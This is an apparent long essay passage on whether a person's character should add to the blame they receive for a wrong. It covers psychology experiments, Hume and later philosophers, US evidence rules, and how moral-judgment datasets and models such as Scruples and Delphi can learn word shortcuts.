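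The vice moved blame more than three times as far as the virtue did, whereas the revisions in Monroe and Malle's studies were balanced. One possible explanation is Alicke's theory that people blame by default and make too little allowance for mitigating facts. Another is that thinking about the incident again made everyone slightly harsher. If this added 0.62 points to every rating, the vice would have raised blame by 1.14 points and the virtue would have lowered it by the same amount. The experiment had no group who learned something neutral about Jim, so it can't separate these explanations.

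The accidents raise a more serious problem for the two-channel account. Someone who picks up the wrong tub of ice cream by mistake hasn't displayed dishonesty, even if he is a dishonest man, so the account should predict a much smaller revision for accidents. Murray and colleagues found no reliable difference between accidents and deliberate acts, and treat this as further evidence that the effect of character is direct. I agree that it is evidence of a direct effect, but the effect looks more like the one Rai describes. The estimates are too imprecise to settle this, because they are compatible with anything from no difference to a large one.

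### Does the trait have to be relevant?

The second experiment was designed to test whether a trait's relevance to the act mattered. After judging Jim, 159 participants learned about a trait related to what he had done (selfish or selfless) or an unrelated one (unhygienic or clean). Murray and colleagues counted a revision as positive if it went in the expected direction, up for a vice and down for a virtue.

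Relevant traits changed blame by 0.76 points. Irrelevant traits changed it by 0.14 points, which was not reliably different from zero, and the two effects differed reliably from each other. This is the clearest evidence against Rai's prediction. Irrelevant traits could still have a small effect, because the 95 percent confidence interval for their average effect runs from −0.13 to 0.40, and the upper end is more than half the effect of relevant traits.

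People thought irrelevant vices, such as being unhygienic, were as undesirable as relevant ones, such as being selfish. Murray and colleagues had participants rate how desirable it is for someone to have each trait, from 1 to 7. The relevant vices averaged 1.29 and the irrelevant ones 1.28.

An unhygienic roommate is undesirable, though many people would say that he has poor habits, not that he is immoral. The relevant vices were moral failings and the irrelevant one arguably was not, so relevance and immorality are confounded. An experimenter could separate them by telling participants that Jim is cruel to animals. If they then blame him more for taking ice cream, Rai may still be right about moral vices, but if they don't, relevance is what counts.

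Nadler and McDonnell's story about the escaped dogs gives some support to Rai's view, because Sara's unappealing habits raised blame although they had nothing to do with the dogs. But readers may have taken her lack of interest in her nieces as a sign that she neglects her responsibilities. They saw all the details together, so there is no way to know which ones affected how much they blamed her.

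The experiment suggests that calling Nora "untidy" would add little or no blame if readers already know she chose to stay in bed. If the story doesn't give her reason, the word could still affect blame by making it more plausible that she forgot.

### What someone is like deep down

In the third experiment, Murray and colleagues tried to find out why a relevant trait changes blame. All 351 participants read that Jim took the ice cream on purpose. They then learned that he was typically honest or typically dishonest and revised their blame. They also rated how much his actions reflected "the kind of person he is deep down inside", which psychologists call the true self.

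In a mediation analysis, judgments of the true self accounted for a significant part of character's effect on blame, roughly half (a standardised effect of 0.22). Judgments of intention accounted for almost none of it (0.01), and neither explained the remaining 0.24.

That calculation ignores the signs. The paper reports the effect through the true self as −0.22 and the remaining effect as +0.24. If those signs were right, the two effects would nearly cancel out, and character would have had almost no overall effect on blame. But Murray and colleagues say that participants blamed the dishonest Jim more in every study, so the opposite signs probably come from how they coded the variables or from a mistake.

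The finding also explains less than it seems to. Participants had just read that Jim was typically dishonest when they were asked whether a dishonest act reflected what he was like, so saying yes came close to repeating what they had read. They had also revised their blame before answering, so the blame may have influenced their answers. The tiny effect of intention is also unsurprising, because everyone had read that Jim acted on purpose.

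A stronger test would change judgments of the true self without changing the trait. Participants could learn, for example, that Jim is often dishonest but hates this about himself and is trying to stop. If blame fell, that would be better evidence that people care whether an act reflects someone's true self. Jim's regret would complicate the result, though, because it is also a mental state.

### Would people have revised without being asked?

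Participants who have just rated Jim, then get one new fact and a scale for revising their rating, will probably assume that the fact should matter. This could inflate the effect of character. The second experiment limits this worry, because participants who learned that Jim was unhygienic were also invited to revise their ratings and mostly did not. But they may simply have seen that hygiene was irrelevant. Participants who learned that he was selfish could see that this was relevant, even if some of them would never have considered it while reading an ordinary story.

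The revisions also seem to conflict with Nadler's conclusion that people do not deliberately use character when they assign responsibility. Murray's participants could see what had changed, and they changed their answers anyway. Relevance may explain the difference. Dishonesty is closely related to taking other people's things, whereas arriving late for work and watching television all summer have little to do with reckless skiing. If so, people may knowingly count a trait that the act displays and disregard other traits once they notice them.

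Researchers could also follow Monroe and Malle by having some participants read about the theft and Jim's dishonesty together and judge him once. If these participants blamed him as much as those who had revised their ratings, then asking for a revision would not have distorted the ratings.

A defender of the mental-state account can also reply that the stories left too much about Jim's mental state open. Knowing that Jim took the ice cream on purpose doesn't tell us whether he thought Bob would mind, meant to replace it, or planned to deny everything. A dishonest Jim probably does worse on all three. Even in the stories about accidents, readers might suppose that a selfish man takes less care with other people's belongings, which would count as a failure to prevent the harm under the path model. Murray and colleagues argue that people normally attribute belief, desire and foresight to anyone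 who acts intentionally. But wanting ice cream is different from being indifferent to Bob, and they didn't measure indifference.

An experimenter could spell out Jim's attitude as well. But the more detail a story gives about his contempt for Bob, the harder it becomes to believe that he is honest and selfless, because part of what we mean by good character is usually caring about other people. It may therefore be impossible to change the trait while holding every attitude constant. If so, experiments can narrow the disagreement between the mental-state and two-channel accounts but not end it.

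Murray and colleagues chose minor wrongs for a similar reason. Readers can believe that a kind person once took a roommate's ice cream, but not that he murdered his cat. The researchers expect character to matter mainly for wrongs that decent people sometimes commit, because a terrible act is enough to show what someone is like. Many everyday quarrels are about lesser wrongs, such as Nora's broken promise.

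None of the three experiments tests whether a trait matters more than an act. Murray and colleagues never varied how serious Jim's behaviour was, and participants rated the original blame and the revision on different scales. A revision of 1.76 points therefore can't be compared with the blame Jim received for the theft. To make the comparison, an experimenter could have Jim take either a spoonful of ice cream or the whole tub, describe him as honest or dishonest, and collect all the ratings on one scale.

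## Is it a mistake to let character count?

People tend to blame someone more for a minor wrong when they learn that the person has a relevant bad trait. Experiments can measure that tendency, but whether it is a mistake depends on what makes a person deserve blame, which philosophers disagree about. The answer also matters in practice, because a program trained on readers' verdicts will learn to reproduce them, including any bias in them.

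### Hume's argument

Hume made the classic case for letting character count in *The same subject continu'd*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He was writing about free will, and argued that blame makes sense only if actions have causes in the people who perform them. Anger, he says, is always directed at a person. An act is soon over, and if nothing lasting in the person caused it, it leaves nothing in her to be angry at. The act may still be "contrary to all the rules of morality", but she is not responsible for it.

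Hume supports this with familiar habits of blame. We don't blame people for harm they do in ignorance or by accident. We blame them less for acting hastily than for acting after deliberation, and we forgive them if they repent and reform. He thinks we have all these habits because acts make a person guilty only as proof of something bad in her mind.

Each habit has other explanations, though. Someone who acts in ignorance hasn't chosen to do harm, and someone who plans a wrong has had more chances to stop. Repentance is the least convincing example. If Nora becomes perfectly reliable next year, Sam may forgive her for the missed flight, but she was still at fault for it.

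Acts that are out of character are a bigger problem for Hume's argument. Suppose an honest woman steals once. If the theft came from nothing lasting in her, the argument implies that she deserves no blame, which few people would accept. A defender could say that she must have had some lasting weakness that led her to give in to temptation. But one could say that about almost any deliberate wrong, and then the argument no longer explains why a lapse deserves less blame than a habit.

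Some later philosophers kept the idea that blame responds to what an act reveals about a person, but held that what it reveals need not be lasting. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that blame depends on how much the act shows the person to care about what matters morally. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a blameworthy act shows attitudes that damage the relationships other people can have with the person. If Nora remembered her promise but stayed in bed, she showed that Sam's flight mattered less to her than an hour's sleep. That is enough for blame on either view, even if she has never done such a thing before.

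On these views, traits matter less than one might expect. The word "rude" can help a reader guess Nora's attitude to Sam, but if the reader already knows her attitude, the word adds nothing relevant to the missed flight. George Sher's view is closer to Hume's. His *In Praise of Blame* (2006) argues that a bad act reflects on someone because it arises from the desires, beliefs and dispositions that make her who she is. He also thinks we can blame people for bad traits themselves.

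### People do not choose their characters

On the opposing view, it is fair to blame people only for what they control. Nobody chooses their temperament or upbringing. In his essay *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel counted the kind of person one is among the things that depend on luck. If that's right, blaming Nora more because she is a rude person penalises her for bad luck.

Galen Strawson went further, arguing that to be truly responsible for your character, you would have to have chosen it. You would have made that choice with an earlier character, which you would also need to have chosen, and so on without end.

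One objection is that Nora's decision to stay in bed also came from the person she is, so if unchosen causes rule out blame, nobody deserves blame for anything. Strawson accepts something close to that. But most defenders of the control view mean something more ordinary by control, such as being able to see a good reason to get up and act on it, which Nora could do whether or not she is rude.

On this version, a trait can lower blame. A man with a violent temper finds it harder to hold back than other people do, so if his temper makes any difference, it should partly excuse him. In experiments, people usually do the reverse.

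People do have some influence over their traits. A man whose friends have complained for ten years that he interrupts them could have worked on the habit, and a defender of the control view can blame him for not trying. But not trying is a separate fault from interrupting, and someone who adds the full blame for it to every new interruption blames him many times for the same thing.

### Using a trait once

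On a third view, readers may use character to work out what happened and why, but must not count it again once they know. This turns the mental-state account from a description of how people blame into advice about how they should. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a woman leaves a shop without paying for her ice cream. A reader who knows that she is often dishonest has some reason to think she did it on purpose.

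Suppose that 10,000 people visit the shop, of whom 1,000 are dishonest, and that 120 of them leave without paying. These numbers are invented:

| | Left without paying on purpose | Forgot to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customers | 21 | 9 |
| Honest customers | 9 | 81 |

If a reader knows only that a woman left without paying, the chance that she did it on purpose is 30/120, or 25 percent. If the reader also knows that she is dishonest, the chance rises to 21/30, or 70 percent. For an honest woman, it is 9/90, or 10 percent.

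Now suppose that stealing the ice cream deserves 80 points of blame and carelessly forgetting to pay deserves 20. A reader who has to give a number without knowing which happened can weight the two by their chances:

Dishonest woman: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

Honest woman: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26

The trait has added 36 points of blame, all of them legitimate on the evidential view, because they reflect a better guess about what the woman did. If a camera then shows her hiding the ice cream under her coat, no guess is needed, and the blame should be 80 whether or not she is usually honest.

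Some readers will want to add, say, 15 points because she is a dishonest person. On the evidential view, this counts the same trait twice. Hume could allow the addition, but only if the act came from her dishonesty, so a reader who is 70 percent sure of that should add 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 points. A reader who simply penalises dishonest people adds 15 whatever happened. For the dishonest woman, the three approaches give:

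| What the reader knows | Trait used only as evidence | Extra blame if the act displays the trait | Fixed penalty for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not why she didn't pay | 62 | 72.5 | 77 |
| She did it on purpose | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| She forgot | 20 | 20 | 35 |

The last row is the most useful for distinguishing a fixed penalty from Hume's view. Murray and colleagues' results for accidents look more like a fixed penalty.

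Readers can also count a trait twice when they infer it from the act itself. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the woman, concludes from the unpaid ice cream that she is dishonest, and then reasons that a dishonest woman probably did it on purpose. This reader puts the chance that she did it on purpose at 70 percent, when the facts support only 25. Because the reader inferred the trait from the act, it adds no new information about that act. Anyone judging a short story about a stranger can easily make this mistake, because the act is often all they know about her.

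In their study of crime news, Albrecht and Nadler suggest ranking the facts about a person that affect blame by how legitimate their influence is. Motive is legitimate, since a driver who runs a red light to get someone to hospital deserves less blame than one who does it to impress friends. They consider perceived moral character less legitimate, and race, national origin and religion completely illegitimate.

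The evidential view doesn't fully explain this ranking. If people from one town deliberately left without paying more often than others, the same arithmetic would make coming from that town evidence of theft. To exclude birthplace as evidence, the view needs a principle about fairness as well as accuracy. One candidate appeals to the fact that a woman's reputation for dishonesty, unlike her birthplace, rests on things she did.

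### How much does one act reveal?

So far the reader has been right about the trait. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argue that observers often misjudge traits, because they infer them too readily from single acts and overlook the situation. One of their main examples is an experiment by Darley and Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Most of those with time to spare stopped to help, but few of those running late did. Someone who saw only a student hurrying past might have called him callous, even though lateness explained much of the difference in who stopped.

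People seem to show little of the caution that Harman and Doris recommend. White, Norenzayan and Schaller (2020), in *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?*, gave 299 adults four short stories, each about someone who harmed another person. Participants rated the present character of the person who did the harm and predicted what that person would be like in 20 years. The two sets of ratings were very strongly correlated, at 0.91. Predictions matched present ratings just as closely among participants who believed that moral character can change as among those who believed it can't.

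This shows that people will draw long-range conclusions from a few sentences, but not that the conclusions are wrong. Researchers would have to follow real people for years to find out whether they are. The stories also gave participants no other information to use.

One reply from defenders of traits is that a single act predicts the next one poorly, but a person's average over many occasions predicts their average over many others fairly well. Sam, who has waited for Nora dozens of times, may therefore know something about her that a stranger reading about one dinner does not. Defenders who give this reply must concede that a short story about one act is weak evidence of character.

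Another reply is that situations don't explain everything, since a few of the late students stopped anyway. Doris himself accepts that people can have stable but narrow traits. Nora might reliably be late for friends but punctual at work. Describing her as "late for friends" would then be a fair guide to why she missed dinner, but "irresponsible" would wrongly suggest that she is unreliable at work too.

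The objection is weaker against Arpaly and Scanlon than against Hume, because they need to know only what attitude the act showed at the time. But the situation also affects what attitude an act shows. A student worried about being late may hardly have noticed the man, in which case walking past showed distraction more than indifference.

### Why courts restrict evidence of character

In American federal courts, Rule 404 of the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) prohibits using a person's character to prove that she acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. So a prosecutor can't use evidence that the woman with the ice cream is dishonest to argue that she stole it.

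Under the evidential view, jurors could hear about her dishonesty and would be trusted to give it the right weight, but the rule is based on the assumption that they won't. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that bad character is relevant to guilt, but said it is kept out because it would "overpersuade" jurors and deny the defendant a fair chance to answer the charge.

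Character evidence raises two worries. Jurors may overestimate what a trait proves, treating a 70 percent chance of theft as near certainty. Or they may punish a bad person whatever the evidence shows. The notes to Rule 404 quote a California law commission's warning about this second risk. The mock-juror experiments on previous convictions fit either worry, since both would produce more guilty verdicts.

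The rule against character evidence has many exceptions. A criminal defendant may offer evidence of a relevant good trait, and the prosecutor may then rebut it. Lawyers call this the "mercy rule", and the reason given for it in the notes is that it offsets the government's greater resources. It doesn't apply in civil cases, where neither side's liberty is at stake. Either side may also question a witness's truthfulness.

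*Michelson* shows how awkward the exceptions can be. Solomon Michelson admitted paying a tax agent but said the agent had pressed him to. He called five witnesses to vouch for his reputation, and the prosecutor asked four of them whether they had heard about his arrest 27 years earlier for receiving stolen goods. The trial judge told jurors to use the question only to assess the witnesses and not to hold the arrest against Michelson. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction but accepted that a jury might struggle with such an instruction.

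Rule 404 also allows evidence of past misconduct for other purposes, such as proving intent or ruling out a mistake. These uses are hard to separate from the forbidden one. A prosecutor might offer the woman's earlier thefts as proof that she meant to steal the ice cream, but the thefts may prove intent only because people who have stolen before are more likely to steal again, which is the reasoning the rule forbids. According to *Character Assassination*, a law review article that calls for changing this part of the rule, courts use it every day to admit evidence of other wrongs in criminal trials.

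*Correcting Federal Rule of Evidence 404* (Bavli, 2024) proposes excluding any evidence whose relevance depends on reasoning from character, with a limited exception for evidence that rules out coincidence. If this were the fifth time in a month that the woman said she had forgotten to pay, jurors could doubt her explanation without forming any view of her character.

Congress moved in the other direction for sexual assault and child molestation cases in 1994, when it bypassed the usual rule-making process and adopted special rules on similar acts, according to Federal Evidence Review's *Advisory Committee Notes FRE 412 413 414 415*.

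Rule 404 doesn't settle whether character should affect blame, because it mainly limits the use of character evidence to prove what somebody did. A court may openly consider character when it decides what a convicted person deserves. In a death penalty case, the defendant can offer almost any aspect of his character or record as a reason for a lighter sentence.

### When "immature" is an excuse

The word "immature" is a good test of these positions, because people usually use it to excuse a child and often use it to condemn an adult. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before they were 18. Its three main reasons were that young people are more impulsive, that they are more easily influenced and less able to escape bad surroundings, and that their characters are still forming.

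Defenders of the control view would accept the first two reasons. The third, that a terrible act by a teenager is weaker proof of lasting character, is closer to Hume's view. It also fits the evidential view, and the judges added that even expert psychologists struggle to tell passing immaturity from permanent corruption. So each position supports leniency here. Yet the prosecutor in the same case had argued that the defendant's youth should count against him.

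The positions disagree when the person is an adult. Suppose a man of forty screams at his sister because she seated him at the wrong table at her wedding, and a reader calls him immature. For Hume, the immaturity makes him more blameworthy, because by forty it has probably become part of his character. On the control view, it matters whether he could have stopped himself. If he could, calling him immature adds nothing to the blame, and if he couldn't, his immaturity is an excuse. On the evidential view, the word suggests that he lost his temper and hadn't planned to ruin the wedding, which might even lower the blame.

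Calling an adult immature also implies that he has failed to meet a standard for people his age, which doesn't apply to a screaming three-year-old. Readers who condemn the man may therefore be applying that standard, and so judging the act in its circumstances as much as his character.

White and colleagues tested how much age matters by attributing the same acts to a child or an adult. Harming someone on purpose instead of by accident raised ratings of wrongness by about 0.7 points more for adults than for children. It also made participants think less of the adults' characters than of the children's. In a second study, with 660 people, harmful acts again counted more against adults on both measures.

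These results fit the control view, but two other results do not fit any of the positions neatly. In the second study, helpful acts improved opinions of children about as much as opinions of adults. If children deserve less blame because they have less control, one would expect them to get less credit too. Perhaps people give children extra credit to encourage them.

Participants also expected children's character to last almost as well as adults'. For each unit worse they rated someone's present character, they predicted that it would be 0.82 units worse in 20 years for a child and 0.88 units worse for an adult. If they excused children because they thought children's traits were temporary, the gap should have been much larger.

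A third study kept harmful intentions the same and varied only whether the harm happened. Acts seemed more wrong when it did, and age did not reliably change this effect. Allowances for age apparently depend on which feature of the act people are judging.

### What each position allows

The positions permit different uses of what a reader knows about someone's character:

| Use of the trait | Hume | Arpaly and Scanlon | Control view | Evidential view |
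|---|---|---|---|---|
| To work out what she intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To excuse her because the trait made it harder to act well | Partly, for a hasty temper | Only if it changes what attitude the act showed | Yes | Yes, as evidence of what she could have done |
| To add blame because the act displayed the trait | Yes | No, once her attitude is known | No | No |
| To add blame for an unconnected trait | No | No | No | No |

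Sher's view that people can be blamed for their traits doesn't change the last row. Sam can think badly of Nora for being untidy, but her untidiness doesn't make her more at fault for his missed flight.

All of these views therefore count extra blame for an unconnected trait as a mistake, and Murray and colleagues' participants mostly avoided it. It is harder to say whether extra blame for a trait that the act displayed is a mistake. Those participants blamed a dishonest man more for taking ice cream on purpose, which Hume's argument allows but the evidential view forbids.

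## What does a model learn from stories that carry verdicts?

A program that learns from readers' verdicts may reproduce their tendency to blame a dishonest man more than an honest one for the same theft. Its verdicts may also depend on character traits far more than the readers' did, because bad traits and bad acts tend to appear together in ordinary stories. How far this goes depends on what the verdicts in the training data are about and how many stories contain the trait without the act, or the act without the trait.

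### What the datasets label

Several of the large collections of stories with verdicts date from 2020 and come from the Allen Institute for AI. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, with about 627,000 verdicts from the comments. Each verdict covers a whole story and records who was in the wrong, but not which of their actions was wrong or what the commenter thought of their character.

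Lourie and colleagues made a second dataset about acts alone. They took a short phrase from each post's title, such as "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs", paired the phrases at random, and paid workers to pick the less ethical act in each pair.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started from 104,000 one-sentence situations, 30,000 of them titles from the same forum. Workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They also marked whom each rule was for, whether the action was legal, how strongly other people would press for or against it, and how many would agree with the judgment. None of these labels describes what the person is like, but the rules themselves can still judge traits. The researchers' example of a suitably general rule is that it is rude to be selfish, which names a trait instead of an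 action.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 stories of seven sentences each. In one, Stacy wants to get rid of food left over from a party. The story gives a norm (be kind to the less fortunate) and two endings, one in which she takes the food to a soup kitchen and one in which she throws it into a dumpster. The label applies to the act, and since Stacy is the actor in both endings, her character can't explain why one counts as moral and the other doesn't.

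*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgments, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry 101. Given a description of an act, Delphi returns a short judgment, such as "it's dangerous" for "throwing a metal ball" and "it's rude" for "throwing a meat ball". It matched the workers' labels on 92.8 percent of new examples, compared with 79.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. But most of the examples were brief descriptions of acts, so the score is weak evidence of how well Delphi would judge a long quarrel with two sides.

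*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent Delphi more than four million queries. Other researchers later used Delphi as a guide to social norms for programs that play text games.

### Programs that learn conduct from stories

The idea of teaching conduct through stories is older. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes Quixote, a system by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. If a robot's only goal is to collect a prescription quickly, robbing the pharmacy is the best plan. Quixote learns the usual sequence of events from many people's stories about such an errand, then rewards the robot for following it. In *Learning From Stories* (2016), Harrison and Riedl tested the system in a simulated bank robbery. Quixote rewards the kinds of acts that protagonists do, so nobody has to label each act,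 but this works only if the protagonists behave well.

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They labelled each sentence by which boy it described. Because each boy always behaves the same way, a program given the names could label every sentence correctly by checking for "Goofus", without learning anything about manners. The researchers therefore replaced the names with pronouns.

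After that change, their best classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) agreed with the comic on 90.8 percent of new sentences, compared with 81.8 percent for human readers. The classifier had trained on several hundred sentences from the same comic and could have learned its usual phrasing, so the higher score doesn't mean it judges manners better than people do.

The results on other stories were weaker. The same classifier scored 74 percent on plots from an old handbook for writers. But the error rates that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about 74 percent of those plots had the same label, so always giving that label would have scored just as well. On science fiction plots, their best model without further training scored 73 percent, compared with about 63 percent for always giving the same label.

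In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used the classifier to reward programs in three small text games. In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or more slowly by asking questions and persuading the robber to surrender. The program learned the violent route without the classifier, but with it, two of the three versions kept almost entirely to the peaceful one.

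The wording of the actions affected the program's choices. Workers had written three descriptions of every action, and the researchers trained the program separately on each set. It strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets but mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third, even though the actions and their effects in the game were identical. This result didn't involve trait words in particular, but it shows that a model of moral judgment can respond to how an act is described even when the act itself hasn't changed.

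*Story Shaping* (2023), a later paper in this line of work, reports that example stories changed a program's behaviour in ways people noticed, without stopping it from finishing its task.

This is what carries the label in each collection:

| Collection | What has the label | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Scruples, full posts | A whole story | Who is in the wrong |
| Scruples, paired phrases | An act | Which of two acts is less ethical |
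| Social Chemistry 101 | An act | A judgment such as "it is rude to", with ratings |
| Moral Stories | An act, given a norm | Whether it keeps or breaks the norm |
| Delphi's training data | Mostly an act | A short judgment such as "it's rude" |
| *Goofus & Gallant* | An act, through the person who does it | Acceptable or unacceptable |

The full posts in Scruples most closely match how people read about quarrels, and also make it hardest to separate a person's acts from their traits.

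### How today's language models meet such stories

A present-day language model can learn from verdicts during pretraining, without a specially built dataset. In this first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text comes from forum threads where one person tells a story and others reply with verdicts. If someone posts about Nora's late arrival, the next words to predict may be "YTA, how rude". Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how many such threads a given model was trained on.

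Pretraining can leave a model with moral leanings that nobody chose. Emelin and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of acts that kept a norm and acts that broke one, then had them write acts of each kind. With the basic method, 69 percent of the acts meant to keep the norm did so, but only 62 percent of those meant to break it did. The researchers suggest that people in pretraining text mostly behave acceptably, so pretraining gave the models fewer examples of misconduct. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the pretraining text.

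In later training, developers show the model examples of good answers, and often have people or other models compare pairs of answers. The model learns to produce the kind of answer these judges prefer. Moral verdicts can enter at this stage even if nobody labels a story. For example, if two answers about Nora are equally well written, a judge who dislikes her may pick the one that condemns her.

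### Reading the word instead of the act

When a model learns to predict verdicts, training adjusts it to reduce the average of

−log p(verdict | story)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the verdict readers actually reached. The quantity is small when the model gives the right verdict a high probability. Nothing in it depends on the reason for the prediction, so the model will use any feature of the text that helps.

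In a personal story, the narrator supplies all of these features. She chooses which facts to include and whether to call the other person rude. A narrator with a real grievance has reason both to describe the other person's bad behavior and to criticize their character, so the trait words predict the verdict even if readers ignore them.

Suppose a training set has 200 stories, and somebody does something harmful in half of them. The narrator calls this person "rude" in 90 of the 100 harmful stories and in 10 of the 100 harmless ones:

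| | "Rude" appears | "Rude" does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | 90 stories | 10 stories |
| Harmless act | 10 stories | 90 stories |

Suppose also that readers judge by the act alone, so they find the person at fault in all the harmful stories and none of the harmless ones. A model that uses only the word "rude" gets 90 harmful stories and 90 harmless ones right, or 90 percent of the 200. Anyone who tested it on more stories of the same kind would think it had learned something about blame.

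If the pairing is reversed, so that "rude" appears in 10 of the harmful stories and 90 of the harmless ones, the same model gets only 20 of the 200 right, or 10 percent. A model that judges by the act still gets all 200. Researchers call the first model's rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training data but fails when an accidental pattern in that data changes.

Only 20 of the original stories can distinguish the two rules, because both rules give the same verdict in the other 180. In those 20, the shortcut wrongly condemns the ten people who did no harm but whom the narrator calls rude, and wrongly clears the ten who did harm but whose character the narrator doesn't describe.

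A model might judge by the word "rude" and score 90 percent, even though judging by the act would score 100 percent if it read every act correctly. The word is easy to spot, while harm takes many forms and the model has to work it out from the plot. If it misreads the act in 15 percent of stories, regardless of the words they contain, judging by the act scores only 85 percent, less than judging by the word.

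A model can use both the word and the plot, and the word can then outweigh the plot. Suppose 100 stories contain "rude", the act is harmful in 90 of them, and the model misreads 15 percent of stories. On average, the stories it classifies as harmless will include 90 × 0.15 = 13.5 harmful ones that it misread and 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 harmless ones that it read correctly. The probability that the person is at fault is therefore 13.5/22, or 61 percent, so the best guess is that they are, even though the model read the act as harmless. If the model misread only 5 percent of stories, the probability would be 4.5/14, or 32 percent, and its own reading would be the better guide. A model that understands stories better thus gains less from relying on the word, which is one reason to test recent models instead of assuming that they share the faults of older ones.

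### How strong are the shortcuts in real stories?

Single words seem to be a much poorer guide to real verdicts than "rude" is in the example. Lourie and colleagues tested programs that only counted words and short phrases in the forum posts. Their scoring gave equal weight to all five possible verdicts, with 1 as a perfect score. The best word-counting program scored 0.229, barely above the 0.191 for guessing randomly in proportion to how common each verdict was. The best neural language model scored 0.305, and people scored 0.490.

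Word counts worked better on the paired phrases, where the word-counting program scored 0.643, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, 0.783 for the best language model and 0.804 for people. Some verbs usually described the worse act in a pair, as "ruining" did 92 times out of 110 and "lying" did 132 times out of 180. "Wanting", the most common verb, did so only 43 percent of the time. When a phrase has only a few words, both people and programs have to rely more on each one. "Ruining" also describes what somebody did, so relying on it isn't necessarily a shortcut.

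The poor results on full posts are somewhat reassuring, but they don't rule out subtler shortcuts. Unlike a word counter, a language model can detect who called whom rude, or that a narrator describes her own conduct gently and her sister's harshly. In one post, the narrator shut his door in a salesman's face, and a friend thought he was rude. All seven of the post's verdicts in the dataset sided with the narrator. A model that treated "rude" as a sign of guilt, even when it was only a friend's opinion, would get this story wrong.

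### When readers really do hold the trait against someone

So far the readers have ignored the trait. The experiments on character suggest that many real readers wouldn't, so suppose that the word sways some of them. These are the percentages of readers who now find the person at fault:

| | "Rude" appears | "Rude" does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | 95% | 75% |
| Harmless act | 25% | 5% |

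The word adds 20 points for either kind of act. A model that predicts these readers accurately should also add 20 points, in which case it has learned a tendency the labellers really had.

A model given only the word "rude" instead assigns it an effect of 76 points. There are still 90 harmful and 10 harmless stories with the word, so the average share of readers who blame the person in those stories is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 25 = 88 percent. In the stories without it, the average is 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 5 = 12 percent. Of the 76-point difference, 20 points come from the readers' reaction to the word and 56 come from the harmful acts that usually accompany it.

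The two models look alike from outside because both blame rude people more. To tell a copied tendency from a shortcut, researchers have to show the same stories, with and without the word "rude", to people like the original readers. If the word shifts the readers' judgments by 20 points and the model's by 50, the shortcut accounts for the other 30. Without the human comparison, a test can show that a model is sensitive to traits, but not whether it exaggerates the tendency in the judgments it learned from.

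The two problems also need different solutions. Adding stories in which a character's trait doesn't match the act will weaken the shortcut, but no number of them will remove the readers' own 20 points, because those points are in the verdicts the model learns from. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first version of Delphi, makes the general point that a model trained on people's judgments can be expected to match a poll of those people, but not to do more than mimic them. The people whose judgments trained Delphi were mainly educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has pervasive biases.

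Even the first solution requires data in which the trait varies while the act stays the same, and the study of quoted sentences on Reddit had no such data.

### Taking out loaded words

One remedy is to keep morally loaded words out of the data from the start. Emelin and colleagues told the writers of Moral Stories to avoid words such as "assaulted" and "steal" when describing acts. Every writer got the same instruction, so there is no comparison group to show how much it helped. The researchers could still measure which telltale words remained in the stories.

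They listed the 100 words that occurred most often in either the moral or the immoral acts, and put the stories that used them most into the training set. The stories in the test set contained none of them in their descriptions of acts. For another test, they chose stories whose moral and immoral acts had the most similar wording, and for a third, stories with unusual norms. This is how often a classifier correctly told moral from immoral acts:

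| What the classifier reads | Unusual norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| The act and the norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Also the situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Also the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In the first row, the classifier scored 5 points lower on the stories without telltale words than on the stories with unusual norms. It had learned to rely on some of those words despite the instruction to the writers. When it also read the norm, situation and intention, the gap shrank to 1 point. The added context seems to have given the classifier better evidence than those words, but the two tests contain different stories, so part of each gap could come from differences in difficulty.

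The result in the bottom row is the least trustworthy, although it looks like the best. Writers tended to give moral acts happy consequences and immoral acts unhappy ones, so the classifier could succeed by detecting whether the story ended well. The consequence was enough for 98 to 99 percent accuracy, even without the norm or the situation. The instruction about loaded words covered only the acts, so the clue remained in the next sentence, which described the consequence. A similar problem could easily arise with traits. A researcher who deletes "rude" may leave in a sentence about everybody rolling their eyes when Nora walked in.

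### Pairs that differ in one feature

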